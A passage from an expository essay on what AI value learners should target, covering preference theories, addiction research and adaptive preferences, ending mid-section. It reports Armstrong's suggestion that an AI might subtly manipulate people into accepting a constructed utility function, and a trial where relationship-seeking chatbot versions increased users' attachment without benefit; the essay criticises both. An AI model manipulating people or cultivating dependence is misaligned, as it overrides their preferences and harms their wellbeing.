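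The learner would measure liking from people's facial expressions and body language, or with questionnaires. It would infer "wanting" from behaviour using inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), and measure approval by asking people to rate each outcome with a number. With taxi drivers, it could film their faces as they worked, run IRL on their driving and ask them to rate the situations they encountered.

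The IRL proxy for "wanting" does not fit the researchers' table, which gives work a minus for "wanting". Most people with jobs go to work, so IRL would give work a high reward. They go partly because they approve of working, or of what the pay is for. A reward function fitted to their behaviour therefore includes some of their approval, and adding a separate approval score counts that part twice.

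### Bob's diet

The researchers' main example is Bob, who is on a diet but has a sweet tooth. He might see sugar and eat it, see it and resist, or never see it. The scores below are illustrative, use a scale from −10 to +10, and assume Bob takes pride in resisting.

| Outcome | Liking | "Wanting" | Approving | Sum | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees sugar and eats it | +8 | +9 | −6 | +11 | −6 |
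| Sees sugar and resists | −1 | −3 | +9 | +5 | −3 |
| Never sees sugar | 0 | 0 | +4 | +4 | 0 |

A learner that maximised the sum of the three scores would have Bob eat the sugar. A learner that gave approval a veto would rule out anything Bob disapproved of and choose the highest sum among the rest, so it would leave the sugar in view for him to resist. A learner that maximised the worst of the three scores would hide the sugar. The researchers also describe a hybrid that uses the worst score for very bad outcomes, approval for middling ones and the average for good ones, but someone has to set the two thresholds.

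The sum also depends on how the learner scales the scores. If it halved the liking and "wanting" scores, eating the sugar would total 2.5 and resisting it 7, so the sum would favour resisting. The data do not rule out this scaling, because choices do not fix the scale of a reward function and there is no natural way to compare the size of a smile with a survey answer. The researchers would rescale the three functions to make them comparable, but the method chosen partly determines whether the sum favours Bob eating the sugar.

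They suggest choosing the rule case by case, and offer several ways to do it. The designer could ask people how they want their preferences combined, but then endorsement would determine the rule. Fitting the rule to people's satisfaction in hindsight would amount to targeting remembered utility. Weighting each function by how accurately the learner can measure it would not be neutral either, because it would favour whatever is easiest to record, which for the scroller is the viewing log. The researchers recognise this problem when they ask which preference governs the others.

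A more promising approach is to compare the three functions without always combining them. If all three rank one outcome above another, the learner can act with more confidence than any one of them would justify. If they conflict, it can treat the conflict as a sign that a measurement may be wrong, ask the person, or help them think it through. This would often help, but not with Bob's diet, because the three functions never all rank two of his outcomes in the same order.

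A learner could also keep the dimensions separate and let each user's priorities decide between them. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) want AI to recognise human values and adapt to how different users prioritise them, but they warn that the values are easy to misspecify. Bob would still need settled priorities for the learner to adapt to.

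### Letting people's preferences set the rule

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a much more detailed way to combine preferences, in which people's own preferences adjust the rule for combining them. The Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) presents the proposal as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which the AI does most of the inferring and humans build in the right assumptions.

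Armstrong starts with partial preferences, which are comparisons people make in their heads between situations that differ in one respect, such as "I don't want to go down that alley, lest I get mugged." Nobody has many of these in mind at once, so the AI would work out how the person would answer short hypothetical questions. The questions have to be short because a long description could sway the answer. *Full toy model for preference learning* works through the method with a robot that sorts objects into bins. The robot's answers vary with the phrasing of the questions, so each of its partial preferences has an average weight and a standard deviation.

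The AI then groups similar partial preferences, extends them to situations the person has never considered, and adds them up by weight. Meta-preferences, which include second-order desires, raise or lower the weights. According to *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, the AI starts with the highest level of meta-preferences and updates its procedure after each level.

Suppose Bob's desire for dessert has a weight of 6 and his desire to be healthy a weight of 4. If he strongly wishes he cared less about sweets, the AI might halve the first weight to 3 and favor health. If he only vaguely wishes it, the AI might cut the weight by a quarter to 4.5, and he would still get dessert. Second-order desires thus affect the result without always deciding it. This helps in cases like Huckleberry Finn's, where his sympathy for Jim could outweigh his belief that helping Jim is wrong.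 Armstrong says that a weak meta-preference need not overrule a strong love for someone or empathy for an enemy.

People can also have preferences about the method of combination, and the AI has to combine those before it can apply them. Armstrong proposes a default method, which people's preferences can then modify. He accepts that the designers would be constructing a person's utility function, not discovering it. He hopes that the details of the default won't matter much, because almost any version would avoid disasters. For example, an AI might reduce pain by ending all human relationships, but most people have other preferences that count heavily against total loneliness. This is a good reason to expect different defaults to agree about catastrophes, though they may well disagree about Bob's dessert, because that depends on how far the AI lets his wish reduce a weight.

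Partial preferences are also hard to extend to every possible situation. Someone may value happy experiences without any idea of which physical systems can have them. When a critic raised this example, Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning could not yet handle it. He also expects that if an AI told people what they really preferred, many would answer "no!", and he suggests involving them in the construction. He adds that designers who were confident the result was safe might even want the AI to manipulate people subtly towards accepting it. But people's rejection of the result is evidence about what they prefer, so an AI that manipulated them out of it would be overruling the preferences it was supposed to combine.

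### Whether a high-scoring life would be good

A designer can also judge a target by the life it would lead to. Butlin, in *AI Alignment and Human Reward* (2021), proposes that a life that scores highly on a measure derived from the target should be good for the person living it.

Applying this criterion requires some idea of what a good life contains, and Butlin offers two rough tests. The first draws on objective-list theories of well-being, which hold that some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. His list, summarised from the philosopher Guy Fletcher, includes pleasure, happiness, aesthetic experience, friendship, virtue, knowledge, achievement, rational activity and the development of one's abilities. Butlin thinks a designer should worry if a high-scoring life could lack much of this list, though he does not claim the list is correct. The scroller's viewing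 record fails this test, since someone could watch clips all day without making a friend or learning anything. The second test is Nozick's experience machine. Butlin would be wary of any target that gave a high score to a life of simulated experience or brain stimulation.

He applies these tests to human reward functions, a possible target that is more basic than wanting, liking or endorsing. Humans may have an innate disposition to treat some things as good or bad, which serves as the reward signal when they learn what else to value. Food, sex and some social interactions would count as good, and injury and illness as bad. The reward function would not include ice cream, books or particular friendships, because people have to learn to value them. If this is right, everything else a person values developed from their reward function and could have been different in other circumstances.

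A high-reward life would include plenty of food and little physical suffering. It would also include good relationships if people need real friends and family to get much social reward, and Butlin expects happiness to follow. Less obviously, it would involve gaining knowledge and developing abilities if progress in learning is itself rewarding. Some AI researchers propose this as part of the explanation for psychologists' finding that people learn, explore and play as ends in themselves. On that account, someone who had mastered a game would get little further reward from it and would need to find a harder one.

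The assumption about real friends could easily be false. *Reward Function Design* argues that rewards like curiosity, which depend on more than visible behaviour and the state of the world, are central to the human brain. If social reward is like this too, it may depend on what people believe about their friends, and a convincing imitation of a friend could then be just as rewarding as a real one.

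Butlin gives three reasons to doubt that human reward functions are a good target. One is that the boundary between agent and environment is unclear. In standard reinforcement learning, the agent receives its reward from outside, but an animal that finds food has to generate its own reward signal. The computer scientist Andrew Barto concluded that the "agent" of the theory corresponds to something inside the mind that receives rewards from the rest of the brain. If so, an electrode that produced the right signal could give someone a high-reward life.

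A second doubt is whether pleasure is the same thing as reward. If it is, any very pleasant life is a high-reward life, including one in the experience machine. This doesn't follow if pleasure only signals reward, or is one kind of reward among several. Butlin's *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience* starts from the idea that experiences that feel good or bad represent things as good or bad. That fits pleasure as a signal better than pleasure as the reward itself, but Butlin presents it only as an initial idea.

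Finally, people may have several reward functions, or none. The brain seems to use several systems to learn values, and each could have its own reward function. Reinforcement learning may also be a poor model of how people choose, in which case they may have no reward function.

The last doubt is the most serious, because it leaves the learner with nothing definite to infer. A designer could deal with the first two by defining reward to exclude brain stimulation. But the designer would choose that definition because a life of brain stimulation is bad, and the learner could not have found that out from the reward function.

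Butlin's criterion remains useful even if reward functions fail it, because a designer can apply it to any target. But it covers only what is good for the person, so an assistant could meet it and still save the last slice of pizza for someone who would rather give it to a friend.

### Norms for a role

Wanting, liking, endorsement and innate reward all belong to the person the system serves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that designers should instead target norms suited to the system's social role. Their main reason is that preferences vary with context, depend on other people and change over time, so there is no single set to match. A system can allow for some changes by working out what the person would want if better informed. But when people take up a new way of life, or practise an art until they love it, neither their earlier nor their later preferences are necessarily better informed.

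For a general-purpose assistant, the relevant norm is the ideal of a good assistant, one that admits it may not know what someone wants. It respects the person's values, which may take priority over what they ask for, and it might try to dissuade someone who wanted to hurt another person out of anger. When a choice is hard, it helps the person understand the options but doesn't pretend to know which is best. It could do a lot to help the lawyer who would rather paint, even though the three definitions of endorsement give different answers about what she should do. It would still learn her preferences, but it would use them as information about how to help her rather than try to maximise them.

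Somebody still has to decide what makes a good assistant. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that the people a system affects should negotiate its norms, which should be justifiable to each of them on grounds nobody could reasonably reject. A majority would not always be enough. Copyright holders, for instance, might have a veto even if most users wanted a model that could generate copyrighted stories. If people failed to agree in practice, designers could use the norms that people would hypothetically agree to, and could also let people run separate systems wherever this did little harm to others.

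Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that people will find it easier to agree on some principles than on a ranking of every possible outcome, which seems right. Road users, for example, can agree on who gives way at a junction without agreeing on whose journey matters most. But late-night scrolling affects almost nobody else, so the scroller could have a separate system that followed their own goals. Its designer would again have to ask whether those goals are what the scroller wants, enjoys or endorses.

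### Values with reasons attached

An assistant that respects people's values has to tell those values apart from passing wishes. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, propose "thick models of value" for this purpose. They borrow "thick" from philosophy, where "courageous" is a thick concept because it both describes and praises someone, while "good" is thin because it only praises. A thick model would represent how values relate to one another and why people hold them. It could record, for example, that someone looks after their health so they can be there for their children.

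A score or a ranking leaves out a person's reasons. Bob's approval of never seeing sugar is +4 whether he wants to keep up with his children or is ashamed because his colleagues mock him, but a good assistant would respond differently in the two cases. Edelman and colleagues point out that people who put their careers before their relationships have the same preference ranking whether they are ambitious or giving in to social pressure. Economists who correct preferences for bias or missing information have the same problem as Bernheim and Rangel, because they need a standard from outside the preferences. Written principles can include reasons, but if they are unstructured text, nothing in the method distinguishes values from slogans.

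Edelman and colleagues also worry that institutions replace people's values with metrics. A user's desire for meaningful connection becomes an engagement metric in the recommender system, then "daily active users" for the company and quarterly revenue in the market. They want a representation that keeps the original value intact at each stage, so that nobody could mistake compulsive scrolling for connection.

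Edelman and colleagues compare a thick model to a grammar, which restricts how people can form sentences but not what they can say. The model would likewise restrict what can count as a value and leave people to decide which values to hold. But people disagree much more about values than about grammar. Edelman and colleagues give love, responsibility and community as examples of legitimate values, and contrast them with tastes, fads and addictions. Someone who has collected trainers for forty years might object to a system that classed his collecting as a taste.

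A better reply is that no method of learning values is neutral. People could compare endlessly many pairs of outcomes, so a designer has to choose which to ask about. To find out whether someone values integrity, a designer might ask what they would do when the truth would hurt a friend, but choosing that question already requires knowing something about integrity. It is better to state such assumptions openly, where people can dispute them, than to hide them in the choice of questions. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations, so it is not yet clear whether anyone can state these assumptions well enough for a machine to use.

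### Flourishing

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) say AI systems should aim to support human and ecological flourishing while remaining safe. They compare current alignment work with twentieth-century psychology, which concentrated on mental illness. Its tests could detect depression but did not specify what a good life contained. An AI system that only avoids harm might likewise be safe without doing people much good.

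On their account, people who flourish are well in body and mind, have a sense of purpose, good character and close relationships, and are satisfied with their lives. This overlaps with Butlin's list, but life satisfaction depends on how people judge their own lives. An assistant that aimed at flourishing would have reason to help the scroller get to sleep, even if the late clips were enjoyable. It would also have reason to interfere with many of the user's other choices. Laukkonen and colleagues warn that designers could build in a narrow view of the good life, nudge users towards it and call this benevolence.

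To prevent this, they would let users choose what their own systems aim at. One user could authorise a system to help align their immediate actions with their "higher-order goals", which Laukkonen and colleagues call consented guidance. Another could choose a system that strictly followed instructions. This protects people from a designer's idea of flourishing, but it also means that systems aim at flourishing only for users who choose it. Users can also change their minds. The scroller might authorise guidance at six in the evening and switch to strict obedience at midnight. If the guidance is meant to serve higher-order goals, the system should presumably keep to the earlier choice, but if users have the right to choose their own target, it is hard to see why they could not change it at midnight.

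## Addiction and compulsive use

Many people addicted to a drug sincerely resolve to stop and then take it again, sometimes without expecting to enjoy it much. This conflict can recur every day for years. Others still enjoy the drug, and some would not want to give it up. A value learner that serves any of these people has to determine whether their drug use shows what they value, and the answer depends partly on what keeps them using.

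### How repeated use can strengthen "wanting"

Robinson and Berridge proposed incentive-sensitisation theory in 1993. It builds on a finding from the 1980s that some effects of a drug grow with repeated doses, even though many others weaken as tolerance develops. Rats given amphetamine at intervals run about more after later doses than after the first, and their brains release more dopamine. Robinson and Berridge report that this sensitisation develops much more readily in some individuals than in others, and can last for years after the last dose.

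Experiments on dopamine-depleted rats suggest that dopamine produces "wanting" rather than pleasure. If so, a sensitised person feels a stronger pull than before on meeting a cue for the drug, whether or not the drug has become more pleasant. Because sensitisation outlasts drug use, the pull can return after months of abstinence. While most neuroscientists believed that dopamine produced pleasure, nobody saw what sensitisation had to do with addiction. It should have made drugs more enjoyable, so that users could take less and enjoy it as much, which is not what happens to addicted people.

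The pull of an addictive drug comes in bursts, when a person sees a cue or vividly imagines taking the drug, and stress or excitement can strengthen it. It also depends on the setting. Flight attendants who smoke typically feel no craving for most of a long flight, when they know they can't have a cigarette, and start to crave one as the plane nears its destination.

Robinson and Berridge apply the theory only to a minority of users. Between 25 and 40 per cent of people who try heroin become addicted, and many who misuse drugs in their late teens or twenties stop on their own by their thirties or forties. These people may have taken drugs for company, pleasure or relief without ever becoming sensitised.

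The theory requires only that "wanting" grow out of proportion to liking, so pleasure need not fade. Robinson and Berridge made this point in reply to critics who thought the theory did require pleasure to fade, and who pointed out that addicted people often still like their drug. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed an alcohol disorder reported wanting alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable.

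Some of the best human evidence comes from a side effect of Parkinson's drugs. Untreated Parkinson's patients are less likely than other people to misuse drugs or gamble compulsively. But up to 45 per cent of patients who take drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors may develop strong new urges, which sometimes lead to compulsive gambling, shopping or binge eating. Some patients crave far more of their dopamine medication than doctors prescribe, yet do not necessarily like it more than other patients do.

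### Working for a dose that feels like nothing

"Wanting" may even affect behavior without the person noticing it. The researcher Marian Fischman let cocaine users choose between two buttons that each delivered an infusion into a vein. On one day, one button gave saline and the other gave a dose of cocaine too low to cause any pleasure or arousal that the users could report, or any effect on the heart and circulation that the researchers could detect. The users said that both buttons were worthless and gave only placebo, and they often insisted that they were trying both equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. In a similar study, opioid users worked for a very low dose of morphine that they took to be placebo, but did not work for real placebo.

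Robinson and Berridge interpret these results as "wanting" without conscious desire or conscious pleasure. The users' reports are strong evidence against felt pleasure but weaker evidence against "liking", which need not be conscious. A learned tendency to press one button could also have contributed. Whatever the explanation, an inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) system trained on the button presses would assign the low dose a positive value, even though the users would have said it was worth nothing.

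### Relief, habit and opioids

Other theories of addiction would lead a learner to different conclusions from the same drug use. The dominant theory in the twentieth century was that people start taking drugs for pleasure and continue in order to avoid withdrawal. In its formal version, each dose sets off a pleasant process and then an unpleasant one that counteracts it. With repeated use the unpleasant process grows, so the drug gives less pleasure and stopping brings more distress. If that is right, an addicted person's choice tracks how they feel, at least in the short run, because taking the drug is less unpleasant than going without.

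Robinson and Berridge accept that many people take drugs for relief, but they doubt that seeking relief is the main problem in addiction. People often relapse long after withdrawal has ended. Cocaine users can become addicted even though their withdrawal symptoms may be modest and brief. Even happy events, such as a promotion, reportedly make relapse more likely in some people. Withdrawal may also drive drug use partly by strengthening "wanting", so the two explanations overlap.

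On habit theories, drug use becomes an automatic response to a situation. The psychologist Edwin Guthrie was once telling a visitor that eating an apple was a good way to avoid smoking when the visitor pointed out that Guthrie was smoking. A habit like this reveals almost nothing about what the smoker currently values. But such habits take over when attention lapses, whereas addicted people often have to raise money, find a seller and negotiate, and the problems differ from day to day. Some habit theorists therefore add that addictive habits have a "Must Do!" quality. Robinson and Berridge reply that this brings motivation back into the explanation, which seems right, although habit could still explain many of the scroller's thumb movements.

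Most of the original evidence for sensitisation came from stimulants such as cocaine, so a more recent dispute concerns heroin and other opioids. In one brain-scanning study, a dose of heroin gave addicted people euphoria but had no measurable effect on dopamine. Badiani and colleagues found that people enjoy heroin more at home and cocaine more elsewhere, and that both people and rats prefer to take the drugs in the same pattern. They conclude that no existing computational model of reward fully fits these results.

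Robinson and Berridge (2026), in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, argue that it can. They point out that the people in the negative scans had used heroin for about a decade and had taken methadone, another opioid, only 24 hours earlier, when tolerance can hide sensitisation. In people who had used opioids without becoming dependent, morphine changed the scanner's measure of dopamine by 8 to 9 per cent. This may reflect a large rise in dopamine, since in one earlier experiment it took a fivefold rise to change the measure by 10 per cent. Many studies also find that cues for opioids activate reward regions and bring on craving. Robinson and Berridge accept the finding about setting, but say it concerns where people prefer to use each drug, not why some of them can't stop.

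They concede that the human evidence on opioids and dopamine is scant and somewhat contradictory, and that neither of their two positive scanning studies used heroin itself. The theory is therefore better supported for stimulants than for opioids. But the disputed heroin scan fits one part of their view, since it recorded euphoria without a measurable rise in dopamine.

### Whether addiction is compulsive

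If addicted people could not help taking drugs, a value learner could ignore their drug use as it would ignore a sneeze. Heyman (2017) sets out an old argument that they cannot help it: people do not willingly do what they know is bad for them, yet addicts who know the harm relapse, so they must be unable to abstain. More than four hundred years ago, British clergy already called drunkenness a disease that robbed its victims of "all rules of reason".

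Opponents reply that drug use is a choice like any other, because addicted people often resist temptation, pick their moments and cut down in response to rewards or threats. Robinson and Berridge agree with these observations. Taking heroin is not like being carried off by a strong wind, which was Aristotle's example of compulsion. They propose a different kind, motivational compulsion, which distorts choice instead of bypassing it. A starving person can refuse food once or even many times, but few could refuse it every time. Someone recovering from addiction may have to resist hundreds of urges, and a single failure can start a binge.

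This account is more plausible than either extreme, but it makes the learner's task harder. Someone acting on a motivational compulsion responds to prices, threats and opportunities just as someone acting on an ordinary preference does, so the learner cannot infer from this response that the person values what they choose.

### A number for the pull

The state factor κ of Zhang and colleagues, which sensitisation raises above 1, makes the distortion easier to calculate. If r is the learned value of a cue and log is the natural logarithm, the usual rule and the one for reversals, such as a repellent taste becoming attractive, are:

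usual case: pull = κr

reversals: pull = r + log κ

Zhang and colleagues explain why they did not model reversals by making κ negative. If someone likes three dishes to different degrees and then falls ill, a negative κ would make the favourite the most disgusting of the three, when in fact it often remains the least disgusting. Shifting every value up or down by the same amount keeps the order.

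Each kind of reward has its own κ, which is why a drug user mostly "wants" drugs and a binge eater mostly "wants" food. In the full model, κ acts only on the immediate reward, not on those expected later. Zhang and colleagues note that this gives the model the same form as quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which economists use to describe people who give extra weight to the present. They tested the idea on rats that had learned that one cue predicted a second cue, which predicted sugar. Amphetamine and earlier sensitisation chiefly increased the firing of reward neurons in response to the second cue, which came just before the sugar. Responses to the first cue, which gave the earliest sign of sugar, and to the sugar itself increased much less.

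Now suppose that someone enjoys a drug at 1 and an alternative, such as an evening with friends, at 1.5. The learned values match these enjoyments, and the person chooses by the softmax rule with β = 1. Without any cue for the drug, they choose it with probability e¹/(e¹ + e^1.5), or 38 per cent. A cue then raises κ for the drug to 3:

| State of the person | Pull of the drug | Chance of choosing the drug | Inferred reward of drug minus alternative |
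|---|---|---|---|
| No cue, κ = 1 | 1 | 38% | −0.5 |
| Cue, κ = 3, multiplied | 3 | 82% | +1.5 |
| Cue, κ = 3, logarithm added | 2.1 | 65% | +0.6 |

In the usual case, a learner trained only on choices made near the cue would infer that the drug was better by 1.5. But the person enjoys the drug 0.5 less than the alternative. More data of the same kind would only make the learner more confident in the wrong answer.

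The two rules differ most for a drug with no learned value left. Multiplying zero by 3 gives the drug no pull, while adding the logarithm of 3 gives it a pull of about 1.1. A drug that has only recently stopped being enjoyable could keep some pull under either rule, because its learned value may lag behind. Robinson and Berridge describe an extreme case in which researchers stimulated the amygdala, a region that recruits the "wanting" system, whenever rats came near a rod that gave them painful shocks. The rats climbed over a barrier to reach the rod and touched it again and again. Multiplying a negative value by 3 would have made the rod more repellent, so only the additive rule could describe the rats' behavior.

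### Rational addiction

In *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988), the economists Becker and Murphy argue that even people with strong addictions usually have stable preferences, look ahead and maximise their lifetime utility. If they are right, the learner in this example may have made no mistake.

In their model, a person's utility at any moment depends on current consumption of the addictive good, c, on consumption of everything else, and on a stock S left by past consumption of the addictive good. In the simplest version the stock changes at the rate

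dS/dt = c − δS

so each dose adds to it, and the effects of old doses fade at the rate δ. If the good is harmful, a larger stock lowers utility, which is how the model represents tolerance. A larger stock can also make the next dose more valuable. Each dose therefore has a full price, made up of what the person pays for it and the future harm that it will do. People are potentially addicted if consuming more now leads them to consume more later. This happens when past use raises the value of the next dose by more than it raises the full price.

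The model explains some behavior that looks irrational. Someone with a strong addiction will stop abruptly or not at all, because cutting down a little today is worthwhile only if consumption will also be low tomorrow. A temporary shock can also have permanent effects. A soldier who takes heroin under the stress of war may come home with such a large stock of past consumption that continuing is his best plan, although he would never have started in peacetime.

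Critics objected that real addicts are often miserable. Becker and Murphy reply that many people become addicted because they are unhappy, and would be even unhappier without the drug. They compare smokers who say they want to stop but can't to single people who say they want to marry but can't. In their view, such smokers will stop once they find a way to make the long-term benefits outweigh the short-term disadvantages of stopping. A value learner that accepted this would count smoking as evidence of preference and give little weight to what smokers say about wanting to stop.

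Unlike pure short-sightedness, the theory predicts that people will cut down as soon as they learn that the price will rise. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* argues that earlier evidence for this was fragile, and offers a better test using cigarette taxes that American states had enacted but not yet imposed. Smokers did cut down after the announcements. This is good evidence that they look ahead, but it doesn't show that they approve of what they foresee, because a smoker who expects to give in to an unwanted craving has the same reason to prepare for the tax.

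### Time limits on a phone

A trial with phone users better separates foresight from self-control. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults and recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. It was still 19 minutes a day lower than in the control group during the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower during the three weeks after that. Current use therefore increases later use, as Becker and Murphy assume.

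The participants knew about the payments three weeks in advance and correctly predicted that the effects would last. If they had planned ahead as the theory requires, they would have started cutting down early to make the paid weeks easier. But their actual response was at most modest, about 12 per cent of what full foresight implied.

The other part of the trial challenges rational addiction more directly. Allcott and colleagues let some participants set daily limits on each app, which took effect the next day and in most cases could not be immediately overridden. Without being paid to, 78 per cent set limits that restricted their use and kept them to the end. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. Someone following a consistent plan gains nothing from a lock on the phone, because it only removes an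 option they would not have taken. Participants in such experiments may set limits merely to please the researchers, but that is less likely to explain limits kept for twelve weeks.

Allcott and colleagues combined these results in a model and estimated that self-control problems caused 31 per cent of use, or an average of 48 minutes a day. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report in *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same trial, that self-control problems added less than ten minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than a hundred for 13 per cent. The trial took place in 2020, before short videos became so popular. Its surveys also guided people through setting limits that matched their own ideal, which probably made the effect larger.

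The 31 per cent estimate compares what people do with what they would have chosen in advance. It does not show "wanting" without liking, because the trial did not measure how much people enjoyed each session. When payments cut people's use, they reported better concentration, but their happiness and life satisfaction did not change significantly. A learner that targeted people's advance choices would cut the average participant's use by about a third, but one that targeted enjoyment would find little reason in these results to cut it at all.

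### Missing a chatbot

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) looked directly for a growing gap between wanting and liking. Their two main trials involved 3,534 British adults. They adjusted one language model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, talked about itself and tried to form a bond. In the larger trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to one of these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, people talked to a version only once.

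After each conversation, participants rated how likeable and engaging the AI was on scales from 0 to 100. At first they found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the relationship-seeking versions and grown to like the others. Over the same month, participants grew sadder each week about their conversations ending, and this separation distress rose faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Those versions also left people more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Using them for a month had no discernible benefit for emotional or social health.

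Kirk and colleagues then sorted the participants by whether their own liking and separation distress had risen or fallen:

| | Distress rose | Distress fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

They describe the 23 per cent as wanting the AI more while liking it less, and treat this as a sign that dependence may be forming. But most participants, about 63 per cent, showed no split, since their liking and distress moved in the same direction. The sorting also used only the direction of each change, so the 23 per cent includes anyone whose liking fell and whose distress rose, however slightly. The figure covers all five versions of the AI, and the relationship-seeking versions made the pattern more common by about one extra person in every 23.

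A bigger problem is that separation distress is only a proxy for "wanting". Each week, participants rated a single statement about feeling sad that the conversations had finished. People can feel this sadness without reminders of the AI triggering an urge to use it. Most of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access to the AI, which is as consistent with ordinary regret at an ending as with dependence. When tested, 44 per cent gave up some time to say goodbye to the AI, but on average, participants with relationship-seeking versions were not significantly more likely to do so than those with relationship-avoiding ones. The trial is good evidence that an AI's appeal can fade while attachment to it grows. A test of "wanting" would have to measure whether cues such as notifications draw people back.

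### Four cases

Philosophers have imagined cases that separate the targets more cleanly than trials do. Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, describes three addicts who all crave and take the same drug. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and struggles against it, but fails to resist the craving. The willing addict is glad to be addicted, and would do whatever was necessary to get his craving back if it faded, as the teaching page *Frankfurt's Theory* explains. The unreflective addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has no view about which of his desires should prevail.

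In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes an addiction that involves no pleasure. He imagines offering to make you an addict who wakes each morning wanting an injection, and to supply the drug for the rest of your life. The injection would be neither pleasant nor painful, and the desire would become painful only if you had to wait more than an hour, which you never would. Parfit thought most people would turn the offer down.

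| Target | Unwilling addict | Willing addict | Unreflective addict | Parfit's drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | Supply the drug | Supply the drug | Supply the drug | Supply it, and perhaps create the addiction |
| Enjoyment | Depends on the pleasure and pain it brings | Depends on the pleasure and pain it brings | Depends on the pleasure and pain it brings | Supply it to prevent pain, but don't create the addiction |
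| Endorsement | Help the person stop | Supply the drug | No answer | Respect a refusal of the offer |

Choice is the worst target here. A learner that targets it would treat Frankfurt's three addicts alike because they behave alike, and if it simply adds up satisfied desires, it would favour accepting Parfit's offer. Russell's version, which targets preferences over complete futures, avoids accepting the offer if the learner correctly predicts that you would refuse such a life. Parfit's case is also less far-fetched than it looks, since Fischman's cocaine users worked for a dose that had no effect they could feel. A learner that relied on their button presses would have kept supplying it.

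A learner that targets enjoyment handles Parfit's drug well, because an injection that feels like nothing adds no enjoyment. It has more trouble with a drug that the addict still enjoys, as the drinkers in the ten-year study still enjoyed alcohol. Suppose the drug in the earlier example gave an enjoyment of 2 instead of 1, against 1.5 for the evening with friends. Choice and enjoyment would then both favour the drug, even for an unwilling addict who longs to be free of it. A hedonist can point to the hangovers, illness and lost friendships that follow, which probably outweigh the pleasure for most serious addictions. But if they did not, the learner would keep supplying the drug and treat the person's wish to stop as a mistake, which is hard to accept.

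Endorsement is the most convincing target for the unwilling addict, whom incentive-sensitisation theory describes best. It gives no guidance about the unreflective addict, who hasn't considered whether he approves of his desire. A designer could ask what he would approve of if he thought about it, but he may have no settled view, and the question might create one. For him, a learner has to rely on something else, such as how much the addict enjoys the drug and what it does to his health.

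Combining the targets runs into the same difficulty as with Bob's diet, because the designer must first decide whether an unwilling addict's disapproval outweighs his craving and any enjoyment. An assistant that followed the norms of its role, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose, could do more for him than one that combined scores by a fixed rule. It might help him avoid cues or hold him to a limit he had set in advance.

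The willing addict is the hardest case for endorsement, because his approval may itself be a product of the addiction. Someone who has lost a job and a marriage to heroin has a strong motive to believe the drug was worth it. On Frankfurt's definition, the origin of the approval doesn't matter, and the learner should even help restore the craving if it fades. Watson would ask whether the addict judges the drug worth taking when he is calm and not deceiving himself. Railton would ask what the addict would want for himself if he were fully informed. Both questions are better tests than Frankfurt's, but the answer to either could still favor taking the drug.

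Perhaps a value learner should sometimes accept a person's approval of their own addiction. Many people depend on coffee, know it, and would take it up again if they lost the taste for it, and a learner that tried to cure them would be a nuisance. They differ from the heroin user mostly in the harm the drug does, which their approval does not measure. A learner could tell willing addicts about the harm and, if they agreed to a month without the drug, ask them afterwards whether they still approved of using it. Approval at that point would be better evidence than approval given between doses, though a month may remove only the drug and its withdrawal symptoms, since sensitisation can last for years.

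## Preferences shaped by hardship and limited options

Heroin itself may cause a user to approve of taking it. Poverty and custom can also shape what people approve of, and they affect far more people. Preferences that people form or lower because they have few options are called adaptive preferences. A value learner that takes these preferences at face value may help keep people in the conditions that produced the preferences.

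The standard example is the fable of a starving fox who sees ripe grapes high on a trellis, can't reach them, and decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster used the fable to raise a problem for utilitarians who judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. These utilitarians see no loss in keeping the grapes from the fox, since he doesn't want them. But the fox stopped wanting them only because he was sure he couldn't have them, so his preference hardly justifies keeping them from him.

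In Elster's sense, adaptation happens without the person noticing. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes it as a reaction to the discomfort of wanting something unattainable. Character planning, by contrast, is deliberate, as when a runner sets out to love swimming because their knee is ruined. Elster quotes Serge-Christophe Kolm's remark that the fox's verdict would be good Buddhism if he had seen through his desire instead of deceiving himself about the grapes.

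Learning also changes what people want, but those changes tend to last. Someone who prefers the city while living there, and the country after moving, has probably just adapted, and would switch back on returning to the city. By contrast, a person who has learned to read is unlikely to wish they hadn't.

### Contentment in bad conditions

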